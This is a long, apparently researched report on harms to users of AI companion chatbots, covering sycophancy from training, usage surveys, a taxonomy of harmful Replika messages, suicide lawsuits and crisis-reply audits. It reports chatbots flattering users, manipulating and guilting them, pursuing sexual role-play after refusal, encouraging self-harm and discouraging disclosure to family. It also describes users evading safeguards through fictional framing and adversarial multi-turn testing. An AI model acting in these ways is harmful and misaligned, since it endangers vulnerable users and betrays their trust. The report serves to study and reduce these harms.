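# Harms to Users of AI Companion Products: Recorded Cases, Behavioural Signals and Monitoring

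## What AI companion products are and how harm from them is studied

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Some are companion apps sold for that purpose, such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that some people come to treat as a friend, partner or confidant. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), a review that draws on psychiatry, psychology and AI research, describes evidence of short-term benefits, including better mood and less loneliness, alongside reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm.

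Most people who use chatbots for companionship probably use general assistants. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed Americans who use chatbots for social, emotional or entertainment purposes. In the six months before the survey, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures count users, not hours, and the typical user of a companion app may spend far more of the day on it than the typical user of a general assistant does. Applying a finding about one kind of product to the other therefore needs justification.

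### How a companion works

Every companion runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model alone has no fixed character and keeps nothing from one exchange to the next, so the operator's software supplies the character and the memory. Each time the user sends a message, the software assembles a document and passes it to the model. The document usually opens with the persona, a written description of the chatbot's name, temperament and backstory, with instructions on how to talk. Next are stored memories, which are short notes saved from earlier chats (a sister's illness, a job interview on Thursday) that the software selects when they are relevant to the current topic. The recent conversation follows, and the new message comes last. The model writes a continuation, which the user sees as a reply from a character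 who seems to remember earlier chats.

Some companions also message the user first. The software requests a message from the model on a timer or after a few days of silence, and the user gets a notification on their phone.

Operators earn money from subscriptions, from extras such as voice calls or outfits for an avatar, and from advertising. Advertising income rises directly with time spent. The link is looser with a flat subscription because heavy users cost more to serve, though they also have more reason to renew and buy extras. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe chatbot design as part of a market where engagement is the main measure of value.

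General assistants have many of the same features, and users can turn them into companions. In the Elon survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality.

People bond with such software partly because fluent language normally comes from a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot whose users read understanding into superficial replies. Designers deliberately strengthen this impression with names, voices, first-person speech and emotional language. Freire and colleagues also argue that knowing something is a computer may not stop people from responding to it as a mind. If they are right, a notice that "this is an AI" will be less effective than one might hope.

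### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, for example when it consoles a user but still writes that their plan is a bad one.

The usual explanation is the last stage of training. Human raters pick the reply they prefer from each pair. Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to those choices so that it gives every reply a score *r*. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

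Suppose raters pick a flattering reply over a candid one 60% of the time. The flattering reply then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score rather than reproducing the 60/40 split, though developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If that penalty has a weight of 0.1, a model that began by writing the two replies equally often will, at the optimum, favour the flattering one by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 57 to 1. The numbers are only illustrative, but raters' mild preference for agreement can turn into near-constant agreement from the chatbot in this way.

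In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too heavily. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies can also make a chatbot sycophantic without using ratings. If a company tests several versions and keeps the one with the longest sessions, it may be selecting for agreeableness, even if no one intended to.

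Maurich Novelli and colleagues go further and argue that training which rewards warm, empathic replies creates a feedback loop, in which the chatbot's validation strengthens the user's belief and the user's next message invites more validation. They synthesise other people's studies and separate the mechanisms with direct empirical support from those still to be tested. In the Elon survey, 35% of people said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

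### How many people use them

Estimates for American adults range from 4% to 27%, mainly because the surveys count different things. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 on behalf of the Pew Research Center. Of these, 10% said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support this way (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

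The 27% comes from the Elon survey of May 2026, in which Rainie and Husser (2026) screened 4,031 internet-using adults and classed 1,000 of them as "companion users". People qualified if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: amusing themselves, sharing thoughts and experiences, getting personal advice, discussing feelings, role-play, companionship when lonely, or romantic chat. Entertainment was the most common, at 66% of the group, while 20% had used a chatbot for companionship when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Twenty per cent of 27% is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys roughly agree about companionship in the narrow sense.

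Figures for romantic use are harder to reconcile with that. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports that 19% of US adults have chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner. Many of them may have tried it once out of curiosity and would not call it companionship. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* offers some support for that reading. Among young adults with a real-life partner, 10% to 15% reported ongoing interaction with an AI romantic companion, and another 20% to 30% had at least experimented with one.

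Estimates of use vary even more for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in 2025 had used an AI companion at least once, and presents this as proof that the practice is mainstream. The survey's definition, as Robb describes it, excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions, but it included chatting about one's day or "anything on your mind". A teenager who had done that once with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered yes. When McClain, Anderson and colleagues at Pew asked the same age group about particular uses in autumn 2025, 16% reported casual conversation with a chatbot and 12% reported getting emotional support or advice. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported that 59% of teenagers in the Pew survey had used ChatGPT and 9% had used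 Character.AI.

The largest recent survey, which Gallup ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and released in November 2026, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third (33%) had used AI as a companion, which Gallup counted separately from asking it for advice (68%) and looking up information (82%), according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). In most countries, users were more likely to give the companionship a medium rating than a high or low one. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, asked young people in 11 countries whether they *have* an AI companion, and more than a third said they did, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

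The best figures on younger children concern what they discuss with AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share rose with age, from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 39% at 13 to 15 and 48% at 16 to 17. The examples of AI shown to the children were assistants, search summaries, image generators and learning tools, but not companion apps. Only 5% of all the children surveyed would take such a problem to a chatbot first. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that just under 50% of Americans aged 9 to 12 have tried a chatbot or companion, but this figure counts any chatbot use and does not measure companionship.

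### Signals and harms

A harm is a bad outcome for the user, such as injury, distress, lost relationships or exposed secrets. A behavioural signal is a pattern in messages or usage that researchers have linked to a harm but that does not prove it. For example, a user who says goodnight to a chatbot every evening shows attachment, but may still sleep well and see friends at weekends. In the Elon survey, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", and it would be a mistake to count all of them as harmed.

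Signals come from both sides of the chat. The user may write about skipping work to keep talking; the chatbot may write that nobody else understands the user. Either can be read at three levels:

- **Message.** A single line can be enough to act on, such as a stated plan for suicide or a sexual reply to a child.
- **Conversation.** Some patterns appear only across many turns. Each reply in a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen a false belief in each other's messages, may look like ordinary encouragement on its own.
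- **User over time.** Dependence shows, if it shows at all, over weeks: sessions lengthen, move into the small hours, and mention fewer other people.

The goodnight message is informative only at the last level, and mostly in combination with other changes. To read messages at that level, an operator must keep and analyse months of intimate chat, which creates a privacy risk.

### What each kind of evidence can show

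Lawsuits and clinical case reports give the most detail about the most serious outcomes. A complaint may reproduce chats that researchers could not otherwise obtain, and a clinician can describe when symptoms began and what else was happening in the patient's life. But a complaint presents one side's allegations, with excerpts chosen to support them, and a settlement can end the case before any court rules on the facts. Neither lawsuits nor case reports can show what would have happened without the chatbot, or how many similar users were not harmed.

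Forum posts can reveal harms that researchers hadn't thought to ask about, because users describe them unprompted and in their own words. However, the people who post are unusually devoted or upset, and readers can rarely check their stories. Donated chat logs are better for seeing whether the user or the chatbot raised an idea first, because they include both sides of the conversation. But donors are also self-selected, and the logs leave out the rest of their lives.

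Studies of logs and posts depend on people or programs labelling the text, so they report how well the labellers agree. Cohen's kappa compares two labellers' observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e, as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, but it works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.8 as good and anything below about 0.67 as too weak to rely on.

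Only operators can count usage across a whole platform. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships or personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. That is compatible with Pew's 10% of adults, because one figure is a share of messages and the other a share of people. Someone who asks about a divorce once a week may also ask a hundred questions about spreadsheets. Platform data covers far more conversations than other sources, but the company decides what to measure and publish, and the data shows how people use the product, not what happens to them afterwards.

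In an audit, researchers pose as users, or have a language model do so, and send the same script to several products. This puts nobody at risk and gives good evidence of what a chatbot will write to, say, a user who claims to be thirteen. But it can't show whether anyone was hurt, and simulated users may not write like real ones.

Researchers can use surveys to reach people whom logs miss and to ask about sleep, friends and mood, but a single survey round cannot separate cause from effect. In the March 2026 Common Sense survey, 54% of children who use AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Lonely children may seek out chatbots, chatbots may replace time with other people, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. Gallup's researchers give the same warning about their finding that young people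 who use AI as a friend are lonelier.

A randomised trial can separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the random assignment makes prior loneliness an unlikely explanation. However, the result mainly concerns ChatGPT as a work tool, since 84.4% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use. Trials of this size also provide almost no evidence about rare, severe harms. If a product led to a suicide attempt in one user out of 10,000, the expected number of cases among 625 people would be 0.06, and no ethics board would approve a trial designed to produce more. Investigators therefore have to study the most serious outcomes through court filings, case reports and surviving chat logs.

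## The harms on record

Much of what researchers know about harmful messages from companion apps comes from one product, Replika. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 35,390 excerpts from chats between 10,149 users and the app for *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, and later teams have reused their categories.

### Harmful messages from Replika

Zhang and colleagues downloaded six years of posts, from March 2017 to March 2023, from r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. The posts included 40,243 images, mostly screenshots of chats. A program extracted the text and assigned each message to a speaker by its position, since Replika's messages appear on the left and the user's on the right. The team discarded 4,853 images with no usable text. The rest were short excerpts, usually a few exchanges that the user had chosen to show, along with the user's comments in the post.

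Two researchers began coding with a list of categories adapted from earlier work on AI harms. The list covered outcomes such as financial loss but had no category for a chatbot that manipulates its user or claims to have cheated on them. Using research on human relationships, they rebuilt the list around the chatbot's behaviour, with 13 behaviours in six categories. On a new sample of 400 excerpts, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was above 0.67 for every category.

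The researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o then labelled the other 33,390 using written definitions and examples. Its agreement with the researchers on the hand-coded excerpts was 0.66. The researchers found harmful behaviour in 454 of the 2,000 (22.7%), but the share for the whole collection was 29.3%, so GPT-4o probably flagged more excerpts than they would have. The paper gives the number of harmful excerpts as both 10,371 and 10,314. The shares below use the smaller figure.

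| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Behaviours included | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial behaviour (10%), physical aggression (8%) | Replika continues a sexual role-play after the user writes "STOP" |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) | A user mentions a bullied daughter, and Replika remarks that it's Monday |
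| Mis/disinformation | 18.7% | No subdivisions | Replika describes the French Open as a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinion (3%) | Replika calls the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) | Replika presents itself as a "weed activist" |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | No subdivisions | Replika seems to know what the user is wearing |

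Some of these excerpts record no injury to anyone. Zhang and colleagues counted both actual harm, where the user reported harm or reacted with an emotion such as fear or anger, and potential harm, where the chatbot's behaviour could have had bad consequences. Their count includes the golf error and a pretend bank robbery. Some users provoked such scenes on purpose. In one popular forum challenge, they gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. The categories are therefore better read as signals in the chatbot's behaviour than as harms.

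Zhang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. A "perpetrator" starts the behaviour and carries it out, as when Replika insulted a user unprompted. An "instigator" introduces something harmful and encourages it or makes it seem normal. In one role-play, Replika arrived with two beers and a bottle of cocaine. The other two roles apply when the user starts the behaviour. A "facilitator" joins in or offers help. When one user wanted to drink heavily, Replika replied that it would be a pleasure to help. An "enabler" approves or fails to object. Replika answered "LETS DO IT!!!" when a user wrote about jumping off a tall building.

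A monitoring system can detect an unprompted insult from the chatbot's messages alone, but it will miss many cases of enabling unless it also reads the user's messages. When another user disclosed a plan to die the next day, Replika advised doing it mindfully, a reply that would look harmless without the user's message. Assigning the chatbot's role from screenshots is less reliable, because the user may have raised the subject before the screenshot begins.

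### Why forum posts cannot give a rate

The 29.3% is the harmful share of the exchanges that users chose to post, which may differ from the share of all Replika exchanges that are harmful. People post exchanges that upset, amused or moved them, and nobody knows how many ordinary ones they leave out. Suppose a share *h* of all exchanges is harmful, and users are *r* times as likely to post a harmful exchange as a harmless one. The harmful share of posted exchanges is then *hr* / (*hr* + 1 − *h*). A result of 29.3% fits a true rate of 1% if *r* is about 41, 10% if *r* is about 3.7, and even 50% if users prefer to share pleasant exchanges and *r* is about 0.41. The forum data are not enough to determine which rate is correct. The people who posted were also a tiny part of Replika's user base, which had passed 10 million by 2023.

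The mix of categories depends just as much on how conversations are selected. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) applied eight of the 13 behaviours to screenshots posted on the same forum between 2021 and 2026. About 48% of their final 2,123 conversations were sexual, compared with 16.3% in the earlier study. The mix partly reflects what language models flag, because the researchers started with 43,851 snippets and kept mainly those that at least four of six models had flagged as unsafe. This makes it hard to accept their explanation that the imbalance comes from the natural prevalence of different problems.

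In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 10,852 harms from users' own accounts, including distress, emotional manipulation and damage to offline relationships. These accounts are more direct evidence of bad outcomes than screenshots are, but they have the same sampling problem. For r/CharacterAI, the team narrowed the selection further by sampling only posts above a popularity threshold.

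The Replika categories come from excerpts that end in March 2023, but newer models can still behave in these ways. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on the same 13 behaviours, using another model to play a user who tried to provoke each one. The average share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. In the five safest models, the average failure rate was 9.5% for disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, and 6.4% for the other nine behaviours. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall failure rate, 3.8%, but failed 27% of the infidelity tests.

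The simulated user was trying to provoke failures, so these are not rates for real users either. Many people would also hesitate to call a fictional character's affair a harm. Still, the results suggest that a model can be good at avoiding hate speech or drug advice but weak at the behaviour that matters in a relationship.

### What the research literature covers

To find out what happens to people, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, searched for studies and theoretical work. A scoping review maps what researchers have written about a subject, and this one did not grade the quality of the studies. The team found 3,137 records and included 119 articles, covering general assistants as well as companion apps. They divided them into five groups:

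- 36 articles on emotional or social dependence on chatbots
- 32 conceptual works on harms in general
- 29 empirical articles on using chatbots for mental health support
- 15 on cognitive overreliance, which means handing over so much thinking that one's own performance suffers
- 7 on "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions or psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use

Roughly half of the 119 articles contain no evidence that anyone was harmed, because they either argue from theory or test chatbots without studying real users. Forty are conceptual, made up of the 32 in the conceptual group, two of the articles on dependence and six of the seven on psychosis. About 20 more tested chatbots on prepared prompts.

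The conceptual works name 22 types of risk. Thirteen of the works mention data security and privacy, twelve mention false information, and only one mentions the sudden shutdown of a chatbot that people depend on. These counts reflect what the writers worried about, not how often each harm occurs or how severe it is.

Diel and colleagues consider the evidence strongest for cognitive overreliance, where experiments found that people performed worse after delegating tasks to a chatbot. Research on dependence is mostly correlational, and Diel and colleagues call the work on psychosis largely speculative. They last searched the literature in November 2025, so their assessment may be out of date.

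### From product design to harm

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, begin with the product. They propose links from eight common causes, such as commercial incentives and training for engagement, to 18 traits of companions, and from those traits to harms that range from reduced autonomy to death. They discuss four traits in detail:

- The relationship has no natural endpoint, so the user has to end it and may feel guilty.
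- The operator can discontinue the product, or change it so much that the companion seems gone.
- The chatbot may behave like an anxious or jealous partner, which they call high attachment anxiety.
- The chatbot may make users protective of it by expressing fear or suffering.

A company that trains its chatbot to keep people talking may get one that acts like a jealous partner and pleads for attention, using language learned from stories about jealous lovers in its training text. Some users may choose this behaviour themselves, and Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". A user who then cancels plans with friends to avoid a jealous reaction from the chatbot has lost some autonomy and some human contact. A designer could prevent this by making the chatbot respond warmly when the user mentions other people.

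They count someone as harmed if a companion leaves that person worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is needed because a lonely person may be happier with a carelessly designed product than with none, and still suffer damage that a more careful company would have prevented.

Knox and colleagues describe most of their causal links as speculative. They collected the traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, which is a reasonable way to find hypotheses but does not show that the harms occur. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan are more confident in a 2025 workshop paper, which Iyer (2025) summarises in *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’*. They blame four design choices for harms they call foreseeable and preventable: human-like features, sycophancy, encouragement to share secrets, and game-like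 rewards for regular use. The best test of these claims would be to compare versions of a product that differ in only one of these features.

### One event, several headings

The lists differ partly because they describe different points in one sequence. A company designs a product, the chatbot writes a message, the user reacts, and something in the user's life may change. When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika replied that they should, "because you want to spend more time with me". Zhang and colleagues label that reply control. Knox and colleagues would probably classify it as high attachment anxiety. If the user began skipping work regularly, a clinician might describe the same case as dependence.

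Zhang and colleagues' category counts add up exactly to their total, so each excerpt is counted in only one category. A reply that is both sexual and coercive is therefore missing from one of those counts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by recording how users rely on a chatbot separately from what happens to them as a result.

All three lists include emotional manipulation, and all three papers warn about chatbots that approve of self-destructive ideas. But Zhang and colleagues have no category for dependence or for grief when a product closes. Diel and colleagues looked only at mental health, and none of their 22 risk types specifically concerns sexual content. Knox and colleagues discuss privacy and disinformation only where they interact with companionship.

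Categories with similar names can also cover different harms. Zhang and colleagues' privacy category includes messages in which Replika implied that it was watching the user, which a language model can write without access to a camera or anything else. Such messages are a different problem from strangers, advertisers or hackers reading the user's chats.

The working list below has eight entries. It leaves out cognitive overreliance because the experiments on it concern delegating tasks, not companionship. Factual errors and bias matter here when they contribute to one of the eight harms. The list also excludes effects on society, such as the possibility that attached users would resist the shutdown of a dangerous system. It includes manipulation at exit, although this is strictly a chatbot behaviour, because pressuring a person who is trying to leave already interferes with their autonomy.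 A single user may belong in several rows, so adding up cases across rows would count some people more than once.

| Harm | What it covers | Closest heading in Zhang and colleagues | Closest heading in Diel and colleagues | Closest heading in Knox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, self-harm and violence | Users who injure or kill themselves or others after a chatbot encouraged them or failed to respond safely | Self-harm and suicide; physical aggression | Severe and high-risk cases | Human death |
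| Reinforced delusions | False beliefs that grow stronger as the chatbot affirms them | None | AI psychosis; sycophancy | Sycophancy |
| Emotional dependence | Reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy | None; control is related | AI dependence | Absence of natural endpoints; high attachment anxiety |
| Lost human contact | Less time with other people, or worse relationships with them | None | Social withdrawal, within AI dependence | Diminished quality of human relationships |
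| Manipulation at exit | Guilt, pleading or other pressure when a user tries to leave | Control; manipulation | Manipulation and deception | High attachment anxiety |
| Sexual content, abuse and risks to children | Unwanted sexual messages, insults, and content or relationships unsuitable for a child | Sexual misconduct; verbal abuse | Inappropriate or harmful content; child and adolescent development | None |
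| Loss of the companion | Grief or distress when an operator closes or changes a product | None | Risk of sudden shutdown | Vulnerability to product sunsetting |
| Exposure of private chats | Leaks, sale or other unwanted use of what users disclosed | Privacy violations, in part | Data security and privacy; data mining | None |

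## Suicide, self-harm and violence

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets published by an app company. Families and state governments have filed dozens of suits, and the chats quoted in the filings are the most detailed record of how a chatbot behaves with a suicidal user.

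### How a companion can fail in a crisis

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, it can respond safely by taking them seriously, asking about it directly and urging them to contact someone who can help, such as a relative or a crisis line (988 in the United States). Companion chatbots can fail to do this in several ways, often in the same conversation.

A chatbot may miss a disclosure of suicidal thoughts because many people hint at suicide, for example by saying goodbye or asking whether anyone would notice if they were gone. A filter that searches for explicit words will miss these messages. A model that has access only to the recent conversation may also lack the earlier message that made the meaning clear.

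A companion chatbot may stay in character when a user mentions suicide, so one playing a devoted lover may reply as a lover would. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in February 2024, alleges that he told a Character.AI character about suicidal thoughts and that the character later asked him to come home to her as soon as possible. That request is harmless in a romance, but a boy thinking about death may have read it as an invitation to end his life.

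A sycophantic chatbot may also validate the wish to die. Acknowledging someone's despair is good listening, but a model trained to agree can also end up agreeing that the user should die. It may then discourage the user from telling anyone, perhaps by presenting itself as the only one who understands. This is especially dangerous because it displaces people who could visit or sit with the user, which the chatbot cannot do.

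Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer, as OpenAI acknowledged about ChatGPT in August 2025. A likely reason is that a model imitates the text before it, including its own earlier replies, so hundreds of intimate messages can reduce the influence of its safety training. Long conversations would be riskier even without this effect. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 87% chance of containing at least one dangerous reply.

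Users can get around some safeguards by presenting a request as fiction. A general assistant can, in principle, treat a sudden switch to fiction as suspicious. The switch is much harder to detect on a companion app, where most chats are already role-play.

### The lawsuits

| Case | Product | Court and filing date | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Character.AI | Federal court, Middle District of Florida, 22 October 2024 (6:24-cv-01903) | Settled and dismissed |
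| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT | San Francisco County Superior Court, 26 August 2025 (CGC-25-628528) | Pending |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Character.AI | Franklin Circuit Court, 8 January 2026 (26-CI-00029) | Pending |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT | Eight separate state courts, 14 October 2026 | Pending |

Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that the chatbots drew her son into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred her claims and that the app was not a product under product-liability law. Google also argued that it had not made or distributed the app.

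In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. A judge at this stage assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling is not evidence that the chatbot caused the death. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. She also wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights that qualifier, which left the defendants free to raise the point again. The Free Speech Center reported that Garcia could also pursue Google for allegedly helping to develop the product.

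The case ended without a full answer to the speech question. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* describes the cases as covering various injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. The settlement terms are not on the docket. On 15 October 2026 the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again.

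Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company is trying to sell its assets, and its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) listed a court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. Forty attorneys general have asked for protections for children in any sale because they worry that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

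Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and began confiding suicidal thoughts to it in November. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively at first, but from January gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family know and helped him draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

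OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had looked for information elsewhere, and had got past warnings by presenting his questions as research for a fictional character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about the log, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still write something dangerous in between. The number of safe replies is therefore a poor measure of safety.

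Kentucky's suit against Character.AI was the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and that the company launched the product knowing that it could manipulate users. Kentucky wants the court to bar the company from deceptive or unfair practices and impose penalties of at least $2,000 per violation.

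The state at first blacked out many of its examples, then released them in October 2026. Horwitz (2026), a Reuters reporter, describes chats from 2025 in which characters insulted a user's appearance and encouraged people to hurt themselves. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had mocked them as mentally ill and urged them to kill themselves. If the email is genuine, the company had at least one direct warning. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear, so nobody outside the case can tell what the users had written beforehand or how the characters had been set up.

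Character.AI replied that safety is its highest priority and that it had gone further than the law requires by removing open-ended chats for Americans under 18, according to Legal Reader. Kentucky counters that a child can still get in by entering a false birth date. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026 and could not. That is mildly encouraging about the current product, but one reporter's test is weak evidence of what the app did in 2025. The bankruptcy shouldn't stop Kentucky's case, because a state can generally enforce its consumer laws against a bankrupt company, though it may have trouble collecting any penalty.

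Eight states have sued OpenAI: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves and others. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the suits rest mainly on consumer-protection law. The states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

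A consumer-protection case depends largely on whether the company told the truth about its product's safety. The states might therefore win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a verdict in their favour would not settle whether it did.

### Violence against other people

Most of the recorded violence involves general assistants, and in several cases the user seems to have treated the chatbot more as a source of information than as a friend. Florida, which in June 2026 became the first state to sue OpenAI, cites chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026 over the February shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in which eight people died. Months before the shooting, OpenAI had found the attacker's posts about gun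 violence and banned the account. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not amount to a credible or imminent plan.

There is less evidence about companion apps. In a Texas suit filed in December 2024, parents alleged that when a teenager complained about limits on his screen time, a Character.AI chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The parties ended the case in October 2026 without a ruling on the facts. Some killings followed long exchanges in which ChatGPT affirmed a user's paranoid beliefs, but those cases belong in the category of reinforced delusions.

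### Audits of crisis replies

The clearest audit comparing companions with general assistants appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. Researchers posed as adolescents and tested 25 chatbots on emergencies involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. The ten general assistants responded appropriately in 25 of 30 conversations (83%), and the 15 companions did so in 10 of 45 (22%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but three conversations per product are too few to rank individual apps, and the percentages combine suicide with the two other emergencies. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

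In *Chatbots and mental health* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found similar weaknesses in older companion apps. They examined real conversations and then sent crisis messages to several commercial products. A small minority of the conversations involved a mental health crisis, and the apps often failed to recognise distress or respond to it properly.

In the *CompanionSafe* tests, the share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. This rise is not evidence that safeguards weaken during a conversation, because repetition alone could produce a larger one. If each turn independently failed 9.8% of the time, 51% of seven-turn dialogues would be unsafe. The failures probably cluster in the harder scenarios. To show that safeguards weaken, an auditor would need to send the same crisis message early in some conversations and late in others.

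### Cases from the press and from clinics

Chung and colleagues (2026) gathered 36 cases from news reports. The cases included suicides, self-harm, psychosis and psychiatric hospital admissions. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) summarise the results in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*. Most users were male, and the most severe outcomes were disproportionately reported among adolescents. Many had used a chatbot for hours a day or had become emotionally dependent on it. The time between first use and the bad outcome ranged from under 48 hours to months.

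These patterns may partly reflect what journalists cover. A teenager's death is more newsworthy than that of a 50-year-old with a long psychiatric history, and a family that finds thousands of messages on a phone has more reason to contact a reporter than one that finds ten. The range of timings still suggests that some users could deteriorate too quickly for a monitor that looks only for changes over several weeks.

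Psychiatric records can include cases that journalists did not select. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a study by Olsen and colleagues, who found 38 patients in a large psychiatric service whose chatbot use was associated with new or worsening symptoms. Delusions were prominent, but the symptoms also included suicidality, self-harm and eating disorders. The study could not establish that chatbots caused these symptoms, because the patients were already ill enough to be in care and clinicians had not systematically recorded how much the patients used chatbots.

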